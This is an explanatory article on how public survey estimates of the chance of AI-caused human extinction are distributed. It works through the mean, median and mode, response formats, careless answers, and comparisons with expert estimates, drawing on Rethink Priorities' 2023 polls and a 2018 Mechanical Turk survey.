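# How the public's numerical estimates of AI-caused human extinction are distributed

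## The question, the answers and the ways to summarise them

A lay estimate of extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the number that a member of the public gives as the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Researchers have collected such estimates in several surveys since 2022. In June 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) asked American adults for the percentage likelihood that this would happen by 2100. It estimated that the national average was 26% and that half of adults would answer about 15% or less. The most common answer was roughly 1%. A newspaper could therefore cite the same poll to report that Americans put the chance at about one in four, one in seven or one in a hundred, depending on whether it used the mean, the median or the mode.

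These figures are all correct, but they differ because the answers do not cluster around a central value the way people's heights do. Many are at or near zero, a good number are at 50, and a minority are very high. No poll of the public can establish how likely extinction actually is.

### Turning a worry into a number

The numerical question is hard to answer. A respondent has to decide what counts as extinction, judge whether AI could cause it before the stated date, and convert that judgement into a figure between 0 and 100, with no past cases to draw on. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, contrasts such figures with the chance of rain or of dying in a plane crash, for which forecasters have long runs of data, and calls an expert's extinction percentage "a hunch with a percent sign". That description fits lay answers at least as well. Surveys can still measure how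 these answers are distributed across a population, however good or bad they are as forecasts.

It is less clear how much a typed number reveals about the respondent. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who answer in probabilities may not fully understand what different values imply, and expected the answers to shift with the wording of the question and the options offered. The LessWrong post *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that when its surveyors asked for an extinction probability, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk. The surveyors came to distrust the question as a measure of awareness, although trends over time usually looked similar whichever method they used. If they are right, some of the high answers in any poll do not reflect a settled belief, and a summary that gives those answers a lot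 of weight will be a less reliable guide to what the public believes.

Survey designers also choose a response format: a typed percentage, a slider, a list of ranges, or "1 in X". The format limits which statistics can be calculated from the answers. In another poll by Rethink Priorities (2023), from April of that year, respondents picked a range to estimate what share of the US population thought AI-caused extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. A range has no exact value to average, so the analysts fitted a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves that run from 0 to 100%) and calculated a mean of 18% and a median of 13% from the fitted curve. The most popular range was 0–10%. Although the question was about other people's opinions rather than extinction itself, the order is the same as in the June poll, with the most common answer lowest, the median above it and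 the mean highest. Ranges also hide differences between low estimates, since answers of 0% and 9% fall in the same range.

### Scales made of words

Many pollsters offer a worded scale, with answers such as "not at all likely" or "moderately likely", instead of asking for a number. This is easier for respondents, but it produces a share of people rather than a probability, and that share depends on which answers the pollster combines.

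In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of American adult citizens thought AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race. The same month, Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% of adults thought AI-caused extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and only 9% within ten. The gap reflects the questions rather than a change in opinion. YouGov set no deadline, so its respondents could consider the very distant future, and "somewhat" is probably a lower threshold than "moderately". More recent polls also use verbal answers. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September 2026 *Politico* poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 17% were "almost certain" that it could. The poll does not show what percentage "moderate" stands for, because each respondent decides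 what the word means.

The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse because both are percentages. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The 26% from June 2023 is an average of the probabilities people gave, not a share of respondents, so its closeness to 27% is a coincidence. If every adult in the country answered exactly 26%, the average would be 26%, but none of them would consider extinction likely, if "likely" means a probability above 50%.

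Questions about concern are even further from asking for a probability. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival, but a person may reasonably be concerned about an event to which she gives a 2% chance. Rethink Priorities noted of an earlier YouGov question that "how concerned are you" can mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious the respondent feels.

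The two Rethink Priorities polls suggest caution in converting worded answers into percentages. Rethink Priorities' June report cited an estimate from the April poll that 66% of adults called AI-caused extinction "not at all likely" on a scale of phrases. When the June poll asked for a percentage, half of adults gave about 15% or more. If the two samples thought alike, at least 16% of adults (66 plus 50, minus 100) would both call the event "not at all likely" and give it a chance of about 15% or higher, which would be an odd pair of answers. The April question looked 10 and 50 years ahead, while the June question looked to 2100, and the longer horizon may account for much of the gap. Asking for a number may also produce higher answers than offering phrases. Only an experiment that gave the same people both formats, with the same deadline, could separate these explanations.

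### Ten invented answers

To illustrate the statistics, suppose that ten people answer the numerical question with 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 50 and 90. The sample is invented, but its general shape resembles what surveys find.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents, which here is 227 divided by 10, or 22.7. The median is the middle answer, so half the respondents give this figure or less and half give this figure or more. With ten answers, the median is by convention halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which here are 5 and 10, so it is 7.5. The mode is the most common answer, and in this sample 0, 1 and 50 tie for it with two answers each.

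The quartiles are the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list, here 1 and 50. The interquartile range is the distance between them, 49 points, and measures the spread of the middle half of the answers.

| Summary | Original sample | After the 90 becomes 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.7 | 23.7 |
| Median | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Mode | 0, 1 and 50 (tied) | 0, 1 and 50 (tied) |
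| Quartiles | 1 and 50 | 1 and 50 |
| Interquartile range | 49 | 49 |

The right-hand column shows what happens if the most worried of the ten people becomes certain of extinction. Their answer rises by ten points, which raises the mean by one point. The median doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the answers, and theirs was already the highest.

Answers far above the median form the right tail of the distribution, which can be long but cannot extend past 100%. These answers raise the mean considerably. In this sample, the three highest add up to 190, or 84% of the total of 227, and seven of the ten people answered below the mean. Very low answers barely affect the mean. If the two people who said 1 had said 0.001 instead, a thousandth of their original estimate, the mean would have dropped by only 0.2 percentage points.

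Heaping means that many answers fall on a few values, such as 0, 1, 10 and 50. Nobody in the sample said 7 or 23, and few people in real surveys do, so a mean of 22.7 or a median of 7.5 may not match any respondent's answer. Heaping can also make the median jump when someone near the middle moves from one round number to the next, even though extreme answers have little effect on it. If the person who said 5 had said 10, the median would have risen from 7.5 to 10, but the mean would have risen by only half a point.

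The median can miss large changes in the highest answers, so it is not always the better summary. Suppose the four highest answers (20, 50, 50 and 90) all became 10. The median would still be 7.5, but the mean would fall from 22.7 to 5.7, and nobody would put the chance of extinction above 10%, where previously three people in ten had put it at 50% or more. That worried minority matters for some purposes, such as judging how much alarm exists in a population. Compromises between the two measures include the trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers, and averages calculated from odds instead of percentages.

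Adding the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around a mean, does not help much either. In the invented sample it is about 29 points, which puts one standard deviation below the mean at roughly minus 6%, an impossible probability. Rethink Priorities thought it very unlikely that a mean and a standard deviation would describe answers of this kind well, and recommended showing the whole distribution. A headline has room for only one number, but the think tank's own press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), gave three figures: the most common answer, the median and the mean. When Rethink Priorities cited the result in later work, it left out the mean.

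### Public figures beside expert ones

The choice of summary matters more because writers usually compare the public's estimates with those of people who are supposed to know more. Insiders' estimates have become common in the press under the name "p(doom)", which Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. These different meanings make insiders' estimates awkward to compare with the public's, whichever summary statistic is used.

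Four groups appear in such comparisons. The public consists of survey respondents who were not selected for knowledge of AI or forecasting. AI researchers build or study AI systems and may have no practice in long-range prediction. Specialists in existential risk study threats to humanity's survival, including pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Superforecasters have a record of high accuracy in tournaments on short-range questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes some who earned the label for geopolitical forecasts on a public website. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in a 2022 tournament on existential risks.

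In the June 2023 poll, whether the public looks more or less worried than AI researchers depends on the statistic used. Rethink Priorities' report compared the poll's results with a median of around 5–10% from a survey of AI researchers, and judged that the public was "not obviously very out of step". That seems fair for the public median of 15%, which is one and a half to three times the researchers' figure. The public mean of 26% is about two and a half to five times the researchers' figure, and a writer could use it to present the public as far more frightened than the researchers. The most common answer, 1%, would make the public look considerably calmer than the researchers.

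Expert figures have the same ambiguity. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented a median almost as if it were a shared conclusion, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes a mean of 14.4% from the same survey. *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, lists an average for one group of experts and a median for another under a heading about how much "regular people and experts" worry. This isn't dishonest, but a reader who skims the list will be comparing different kinds of statistics.

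Critics of the practice use the same material. Shendruk charts the answers of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public together, with a median for each group, to argue that none of the numbers is trustworthy.

The public does not always give a higher figure than experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked all three groups about a less severe outcome than extinction, an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

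## A 2023 American poll on extinction from AI: mean 26%, median 15%, most common answer about 1%

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In response, Rethink Priorities polled American adults about the statement on 2 and 3 June, and estimated that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The poll also asked how likely it was, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%.

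If Rethink Priorities asked its questions in the order its report lists them, every respondent had read the CAIS statement before giving a number, which may have nudged some answers upwards. It varied the order of its agreement and support questions, but does not report a version that asked for the percentage first.

### From 2,407 respondents to a national estimate

The respondents came from Prolific, an online pool of people who take surveys for pay. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so people with a special interest in AI had no reason to choose this survey. It paid £0.60 for about four minutes. Of the 2,503 people sampled, 2,407 consented, answered the questions and passed two attention checks, which are meant to catch people who aren't reading.

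Members of such a pool differ from the country as a whole. Rethink Priorities set no quotas to prevent this but corrected for it afterwards with multilevel regression and poststratification. The regression estimates how answers vary with characteristics such as age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. Poststratification then uses those estimates to predict an average answer for each combination of characteristics, and weights it by that combination's share of the adult population. In an invented example, graduates make up 60% of a sample and answer 10% on average, while everyone else averages 30%, so the raw mean is 18%. If graduates make up only 40% of the population, the corrected mean is 22%.

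The method can correct only for characteristics that are in the model. If people who join survey pools are more anxious about technology than others of the same age, education and party, the national estimate will be too high. Rethink Priorities checked one such possibility by reweighting the sample according to how often people use the internet, and the results barely changed. An online poll cannot reach people who never go online, about 7% of American adults by the estimate Rethink Priorities cites, but including them couldn't change the mean much. The national mean would be 31% instead of 26% if they all answered 100%, and 24% if they all answered 0%.

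The published distribution is also a modelled estimate of how the population would answer, rather than a count of the 2,407 responses. Using a separate model, Rethink Priorities estimated that 13% of adults would answer exactly 0 (with an error margin of 11.1–14.6%), yet it gave the most common answer as about 1%. If both figures described raw answers, more than 13% of people must have said 1%. The report's phrase "most common expected response" suggests instead that 1% is the peak of a smooth curve that did not treat exact zeros separately. In that case, the most common answer may have been 0, whether people meant "impossible" or only "very unlikely".

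Fewer than 13% of adults may reject the idea outright. In a Rethink Priorities follow-up survey on why some people disagreed with the CAIS statement, 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction. Applying that share to the 26% of adults who disagreed gives about 6% of all adults. The comparison is rough because people who would answer 0 may have given other reasons for disagreeing, or may even have agreed with the statement.

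A smooth curve can also hide clusters of answers at 5%, 10% or 50%. This has little effect on the mean but can shift the median more. If many people answered 10%, many answered 20% and few answered anything in between, the median of the raw answers would probably be 10% or 20%, while a smooth curve might put it at 15%. The median is therefore best reported as "approximately 15%", as Rethink Priorities does.

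### Why the mean is eleven points above the median

If the population is split at the median, with *L* the average answer of the lower half and *U* that of the upper half, the mean is (*L* + *U*)/2 because the halves are the same size. The mean is 26%, so *L* and *U* must add up to 52%.

Nobody in the lower half answered more than 15%, so that half's average, *L*, is at most 15%, and the upper half's average, *U*, is at least 37%. These limits are too cautious, because *L* could equal 15% only if everyone in the lower half had answered exactly 15%. If 13% of adults answered 0%, they make up about a quarter of the lower half, so *L* is at most about 11% and *U* at least about 41%. If the lower half averages 5%, which seems realistic when 0% and 1% are such common answers, the upper half averages 47%.

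Half the adults polled gave answers of 15% or less, and the other half gave answers that averaged between 41% and 52%, so the mean of 26% describes neither half well.

The mean and median do not show how answers are distributed within the upper half. An average of 47% there could come from everyone saying 47%, or from an even split between people who said 20% and people who said 74%. It is also consistent with a large group answering exactly 50%, as some people do when they have no idea.

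Rethink Priorities describes the distribution as having "a long tail of people giving higher ratings", which is more accurate than calling it "heavy-tailed". Statisticians use "heavy-tailed" for quantities such as wealth, where a few enormous values can dominate an average. If one of 2,407 people owns $10 billion, that person alone adds more than $4 million to the group's mean wealth. The poll's scale stops at 100%, so one person switching from 0% to 100% would raise the mean by only 0.04 percentage points. If everyone had answered 15%, about 310 of the 2,407 respondents would have had to switch to 100% to bring the mean up to 26%. Deleting a few eccentric answers would therefore not remove the tail.

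Nor is the gap peculiar to extinction. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the public's answers to a different question, the probability that AI systems have subjective experience:

| Date asked about | Median | Mean | Mean minus median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 16% | +11 points |
| By 2034 | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| By 2100 | 60% | 58% | −2 points |

When the median is close to 0, answers can fall much further above it than below it, so the high answers pull the mean up. The gap narrows as the median moves towards the centre of the scale, and here the median is slightly higher than the mean. If the same happened with extinction, the median could rise faster than the mean as the public became more worried, and a newspaper that tracked only the mean would understate the change.

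### Alarm, uncertainty or carelessness

People whose estimates were in the upper half may really be alarmed, or they may have had no idea and given a number because the survey required one, or they may not have been paying attention. The evidence bears on all three explanations, but not equally.

There are some signs that respondents meant their answers. In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely also tended to worry more about AI and to support a pause in AI research. Random answers would not correlate with other opinions in this way. The question described earlier, about what other people believe, was partly meant to detect embarrassment, since someone who fears looking unhinged may still report honestly what they think others believe. On average, respondents guessed that 18% of the population saw extinction within ten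 years as at least moderately likely, twice the 9% who said so themselves. If anything, this hints that people understated their own beliefs, although Rethink Priorities notes that they may simply have misjudged one another.

Other results indicate that some adults who saw a sizable chance of extinction were not alarmed. In the June survey, 68% of adults worried at most "only a little bit" in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and half put the chance of extinction at about 15% or more. At least 18% of adults (68 plus 50, minus 100) must therefore have done both. These answers are compatible, since a person can be calm about something that might happen in 2090, particularly if they are already 70.

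A stronger test comes from April, when Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war. Anyone who gives AI more than a 50% chance of causing extinction by 2100 should pick AI, because humanity can go extinct only once, which leaves less than 50% for all other causes combined. If the June respondents would have ranked the causes in the same way, no more than 4% of them could consistently have answered above 50%.

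If the upper half averaged 47% and 4% of adults said 100%, the rest of the upper half (46% of adults) would have to average about 42% without anyone going above 50%, so few of them could have answered 20% or 30%. It seems more likely that a fair number of people gave AI a percentage that their own ranking would contradict. The samples were different, though, and a respondent who imagines an AI starting a nuclear war could reasonably count it under either heading.

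PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study that measured attitudes to AI by agreement with statements. The study concluded that "extreme, negative p(doom) attitudes are not the norm" in a representative online sample of Americans. That is compatible with a mean of 26%, because a minority giving high estimates can raise the mean that far, but it suggests we should be cautious about assuming that everyone in the upper half of the June distribution is frightened.

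Respondents who answered 50% because they were unsure could account for a good part of the mean. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 how likely the human race was to end from any cause, 19% were unsure about the next millennium and 16% about the next decade. If between 16% and 19% of the June respondents were just as unsure and answered 50%, they would contribute 8 to 9.5 points of the 26, and everyone else would average 20% or 21%. People who are unsure on a worded scale don't necessarily answer 50% on a numerical one, so 8 to 9.5 points is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

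Even people who know the subject are often unsure of their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk about AI and extinction. About four fifths of the 89 people in the main analysis had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments. Before the talk, only 17% were "very" or "completely" confident in the probability they had just given.

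The effect of carelessness can be calculated. Suppose that a share *c* of respondents choose a number at random between 0 and 100, so that their answers average 50, and that attentive respondents average *m*. The reported mean is then

mean = (1 − *c*)*m* + 50*c*

If attentive respondents average 1% and one respondent in ten answers at random between 0% and 100%, the mean is 0.9 + 5, or 5.9%, almost six times the attentive average. For an event that people consider very unlikely, careless answers can make up most of a published mean.

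The formula can also be run backwards, to find what attentive respondents must have averaged for the poll to produce 26%:

| Share answering at random | Mean if attentive people average 1% | Attentive average needed for a mean of 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 26.0% |
| 4% | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 23.3% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 20.0% |
| 51% | 26.0% | 1.0% |

Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation for a mean as high as 26%. Half the sample would have had to answer at random to raise a true average of 1% to that level. Random answers would affect the median even less. If 10% of respondents had answered at random, the observed median of 15% would mean that about 54% of the attentive respondents said 15% or less, so their median would be only slightly lower.

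The number of careless respondents is harder to establish. Rethink Priorities dropped 96 of its 2,503 June respondents (3.8%) and 79 of its 2,523 April respondents (3.1%). These totals include people who refused consent or did not finish, so the share who failed an attention check may have been smaller. A later British survey on the same platform, reported in *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), lost a similar proportion. It kept 1,452 of roughly 1,500 people after quality checks, which included removing anyone who typed more than one nonsensical answer.

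The exclusion counts cover only the inattentive respondents who were caught. Someone can pass two attention checks and still enter a percentage without thinking, especially in a four-minute survey that pays 60 pence, and the counts don't show how many did. But for the average among attentive respondents to be 13%, half the published mean, around 35% of the respondents who were kept would have had to answer at random, about nine times the share that Rethink Priorities removed.

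Careless answers are a bigger problem for claims about how many people give high estimates. If 10% of a sample answers at random, about 5% of the whole sample will answer above 50% and about 1% above 90%, even if no attentive respondent gives a high answer. Random answers alone could therefore produce a finding that one American in twenty considers extinction more likely than not.

Even if 16% of respondents were unsure and answered 50%, and another 5% answered at random, the remaining 79% would still have to average nearly 20% for the overall mean to reach 26%. Many respondents who were paying attention and had some opinion must therefore have given sizeable numbers.

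Respondents may have formed their opinions on the spot. Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI when asked to list three likely causes of extinction, while YouGov found that about 17% picked it from a list. One explanation Elsey and Moss offer is that people don't think of the possibility on their own but find it plausible once someone raises it. Asking for a percentage raises it for everyone. Most of the high answers are probably sincere, but they look more like reactions to the question than fears people already had.

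### The April answers in words

In April, Rethink Priorities had asked the question with verbal answers instead of numbers, and the public seemed much calmer. In that poll, 66% of adults called AI-caused extinction "not at all likely" in the next ten years, but 46% said the same about the next 50 years.

The ten-year result is compatible with the June median of 15% by 2100, because 2100 was 77 years away in 2023. Suppose a person at the median thinks the risk is the same every year. She would put the chance at about 10% over the next 50 years and about 2% over the next ten, and she could call 2% "not at all likely" without contradicting herself. Someone who gave 30% by 2100 would, on the same assumption, put the next ten years at 4% or 5%, and might well choose the same phrase.

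The 50-year result is a closer comparison and is harder to reconcile with the June poll. If people would rank in the same order of worry in both polls, the 46% who said "not at all likely" were also the least worried 46% in June. The most worried among them would then have given a figure just below 15% by 2100, or a little under 10% over 50 years. Some respondents would therefore have to describe a risk of nearly one in ten as "not at all likely", which is possible, since people do use words that loosely, but not very plausible.

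The assumption of a constant yearly risk may also be wrong. The polls are easier to reconcile if respondents expect dangerous AI to arrive late in the century, since they would then give a lower figure for the next 50 years, but harder to reconcile if they expect the danger to come early and then pass. Few respondents are likely to have worked out how their answer should change with the deadline.

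The deadline and loose use of words can thus explain most of the apparent conflict. If some remains, the most likely cause is the format. The first option on the April scale meant roughly "no", and people could choose it without deciding between 0, 1 and 10. In June they had to choose a number, and anyone who felt that 0 was too definite had to choose a higher one. In both polls, low answers were the most common, and a sizeable minority considered extinction a serious possibility.

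### Surveys since 2023

Respondents to the June 2023 poll answered a few days after the CAIS statement made the news, when probably few of them had heard anyone put a percentage on the risk. By September 2026, such percentages were part of ordinary political debate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and repeats an estimate of 10–20% by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Respondents today can repeat one of these numbers, so answers might cluster at 10% and 20% more than they did in 2023.

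Public awareness has also grown. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. In one of its surveys, about 7% of Americans mentioned AI, according to Elsey and Moss. The LessWrong post described earlier put awareness among the American public at 24%.

Polls with worded answers mostly show rising concern. In Australia, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% of adults saw a risk that AI would wipe out humanity within two decades, up from 20% in 2023. In the US, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. These polls provide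 no new mean or median, but they suggest that the 2023 figures may be out of date and that any rise since then may be concentrated in one part of the population.

No national poll from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the question about extinction from AI and published the mean, the median and the share of people who answered zero. Elsey and Moss did not collect probabilities in their British survey, and pointed out that they knew only which risks people perceived, not how likely people thought those risks were.

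The nearest recent equivalents ask about different events or different people:

| Survey | What respondents estimated | Mean | Median | Share at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 26% | 15% | 13% |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026, before the talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 50.5% | In the 40–60% range | Not measured |
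| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Not in the summary | 35% | Not in the summary |

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, which is much closer to extinction than the smaller event. Its summary gives the experts' medians for the catastrophe question but not the public's. For the smaller event, it gives the public's median but no mean or share at zero, so readers can't tell whether those answers have the same lopsided shape as the ones from 2023.

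The Harvard figures are much higher than the June 2023 ones, mainly because of differences in the audience, the question and the answer format rather than the passage of time. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They answered by choosing one of seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%", so a person who thought the event impossible gave the same answer as one who put it at 4%. Kestin and Soares calculated the mean by counting each answer as the midpoint of its range, so both of these people were counted as answering 2.5%.

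The same survey shows how much the choice of statistic can affect the reported change in opinion. After the talk, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if we use midpoints. Most of the audience, 61%, had not changed their answer. Because the ranges are so wide, the median either stays the same or changes by a large amount, and here a modest shift among a third of the audience was enough to move it into the next range. Kestin and Soares put the medians of 50% and 70% in their abstract. A reader who saw only those would think the talk had moved opinion about three times as far as the means suggest.

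## Two studies of extinction from any cause: how many people answer 0, 1 and 50 or more

The polls on AI mainly report answers as fitted curves or wide ranges, which hide how many people said exactly 0, 1 or 50. Two studies of human extinction from any cause give more of that detail. One is a 2018 survey in which Americans typed a percentage, and the other is a group of surveys in the US and China that psychologists published in 2026. Neither asked about AI on its own, so they can show the pattern of answers when people put a percentage on an unprecedented event, but not how high the answers about AI are.

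The average estimates from the two sets of surveys are inconsistent. AI is only one possible cause of extinction, so a person's estimate for AI should not exceed their estimate for all causes over the same period. But the mean for AI alone by 2100 was 26% in the June 2023 poll, while the mean for any cause over roughly a century was 16% in 2018 and between 15% and 24% in American samples from 2022 to 2024. The samples differ, the June respondents had probably just read a statement about extinction from AI, and naming a single cause may make extinction easier to imagine. Nobody has established which of these matters most, so for now it is safer not to use results from one set of surveys to estimate answers to the other.

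### Typed percentages for 50, 100 and 500 years

In July 2018 an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The post *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports the results for 395 people. Each typed a percentage for the chance that humans would "go extinct" or "be wiped out" in the next 50, 100 and 500 years, with the three questions in random order. The choice of phrase made no significant difference.

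The sample was a rough one. The survey's title was "Risk to humanity", so people who worry about such things could seek it out. The intern dropped anyone who typed a number above 100 but reports no other check for carelessness, and the post's counts of women and men add up to 405 rather than 395. Its great merit is that it gives the share of people at particular answers:

| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
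|---|---|---|---|
| Answered 0 | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Answered more than 0 but less than 1 | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Answered 1 | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| Answered more than 1 but less than 50 (by subtraction) | 36% | 51% | 51% |
| Answered 50 or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| Most common answer | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |

The shares of 6%, 13% and 30% refer to people who answered 50 or more, although some copies of the post have lost the "≥" sign and seem to say exactly 50. The most common answer to the 500-year question was 10, which 48 people (12% of the sample) gave, so 30% cannot have answered exactly 50. The post's discussion also compares the 6% and 13% with the shares of people in other studies who answered 50% or more.

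The same arithmetic gives a little information about how the answers of 50 or more divide. For the 500-year question, at most 12% of the sample can have typed exactly 50 and at least 18% must have typed something higher, so people who write 50 because they have no idea cannot account for most of the high answers. For 100 years, the post reports a standard deviation of 23. Given the other figures, it could be at most about 22 if nobody had typed more than 50, so at least a few people must have done so. For 50 years, the figures are consistent with everyone in the top group having typed 50.

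As the horizon lengthens, the most common answer jumps from 0 to 10 and fewer people give it. A third of the sample answered 0 for the next 50 years, but only one in eight answered 10 for the next 500. The 500-year answers were spread over many round numbers, so the most common one is a poor description of what people thought. At all three horizons, the most common answer is below the median and the median is below the mean, as in the June 2023 poll about AI.

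High answers account for a large part of each mean. The 6% of people who put the 50-year risk at 50% or more contribute at least 3 of the mean's 8 percentage points, since 6% of 50 is 3. The same calculation gives at least 6.5 of 16 points at 100 years and at least 15 of 29 at 500 years.

People's estimates for different time horizons are also only loosely connected. If everyone thought the risk was the same each year, a median of 1% for 50 years would imply about 2% for 100 years and 10% for 500. The medians were 5% and 20%. The 100-year and 500-year medians are nearly consistent with each other, because 5% a century compounds to about 23% over five centuries, so the 50-year median looks low. Some respondents may expect the dangers to grow after the next few decades, and others may have used 0 or 1 for anything small.

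Because each person answered all three questions, they may also have spaced out their answers to make them look sensible together. A commenter on the post asked whether using a separate sample for each horizon would have given different results. Another pointed out that, because the questions were asked in random order, this could be tested by comparing only each person's first answer. The post does not report such a test.

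### What people mean by 0

Someone who types 0 may mean that extinction within the period is impossible. They may have a small figure in mind, such as 0.3%, and leave off the decimal. Or they may have no figure in mind and choose 0, the lowest point on the scale, because they feel extinction is very unlikely.

The text box accepted decimals, but only 5% of the sample gave a 50-year answer between 0 and 1, while 53% typed 0 or 1. The intern thought many of the zeros probably came from people rounding to the nearest whole percent. The scarcity of decimals fits that explanation, but people with no exact figure in mind, only a vague feeling that extinction is "very unlikely", would avoid decimals too.

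Comparing time periods is more useful for judging whether people meant 0 literally. Since 34% of people typed 0 for the next 50 years and only 7% did so for the next 500, at least 27% of the sample moved from 0 to a positive number when the period became longer. Anyone who thought extinction was impossible at any date would have typed 0 each time. The people who moved either believed that the danger would begin only after 2068 or already saw a small risk in the nearer period. For example, someone who puts the 50-year risk at 0.4% and expects it to stay constant should put the 500-year risk at about 4%, and could round these figures to 0 and 5.

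At most 7% of the Americans surveyed on Mechanical Turk can have thought extinction impossible in the next 500 years, and some of them may have rounded as well. So it would be wrong to report that a third considered extinction impossible.

Respondents also rated their confidence in each estimate on a slider from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"). The median rating was 80 for the 50-year estimate, 65 for 100 years and 57 for 500, and the most common rating was 100 each time. This surprised the intern, because the few people interviewed beforehand had been very unsure. The ratings are some evidence that respondents did not regard their answers as arbitrary, although 49 people volunteered in the feedback that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

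Even a high confidence rating does not show whether someone who answered 0 meant exactly zero or rounded down a small chance. One comment on *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a person who would agree with experts that some event has a one-in-a-million chance but does not remember the number. She types 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale, and says she is "very" confident because she is sure that the event is very unlikely. Her answer is still 10,000 times too high. Many people who typed 0 could likewise be confident that extinction is very unlikely without being confident in the exact number. The post does not give their confidence ratings separately.

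A better approach is to ask people who give very low answers a second question. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) did this for swine flu in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*. They asked people for their chance of catching it, and of dying if they caught it, on a line from 0 to 100%. Anyone who answered between 0 and 1% then saw a follow-up question with more options in that range. Fewer people ended up at 0, and the revised answers better predicted attitudes and self-reported behaviour.

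The finer answers predicted attitudes better, which they should not have done if people had chosen them arbitrarily. Some people who originally answered zero must therefore have perceived a small risk. This evidence matters because people usually pick a finer option when offered one, whether or not it matches anything they believe. It is less certain that the method would work as well for extinction, because most people can draw on some experience of flu when they choose between 0.1% and 0.01%, but nobody has any experience of extinction.

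If every 0 in the 50-year answers stood for 0.5%, the mean would rise by only 0.17 percentage points and the median would still be 1%. The meaning of 0 has a much larger effect on an average calculated from odds, such as the geometric mean, because a single 0 makes the average 0. An analyst who uses one has to choose a value to replace the zeros, and with a third of the sample at 0, that choice can largely determine the result.

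### Lists with different lowest options

Other researchers had asked similar questions with lists of options instead of a text box, and their lists differed greatly at the low end. Greenberg (2017), in *Social science as a lens on effective charity*, presented several Mechanical Turk studies of the chance of extinction within 50 years. His list had 18 options, six of which were below 1%. According to the 2018 post, the means in these studies ranged from 11% to 18%, and so did the share of people who chose 50% or more. The medians ranged from 1% down to 0.00001%, or one in ten million. (The post's discussion gives the lower figure as 0.0001%.)

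Those two medians came from samples of more than 200 people each, with identical wording. One is 100,000 times the other, even though medians are supposed to be stable. This is probably because the answers formed two groups with little between them. Suppose 48% of people choose 0.00001% or less, hardly anyone chooses the next few options, and the rest choose 1% or more. The median is then 1%, at the bottom of the upper group. If the lower group grows from 48% to 51%, the median drops to 0.00001%. In a sample of 200, a share near one half has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance alone could easily move the median from one group to the other.

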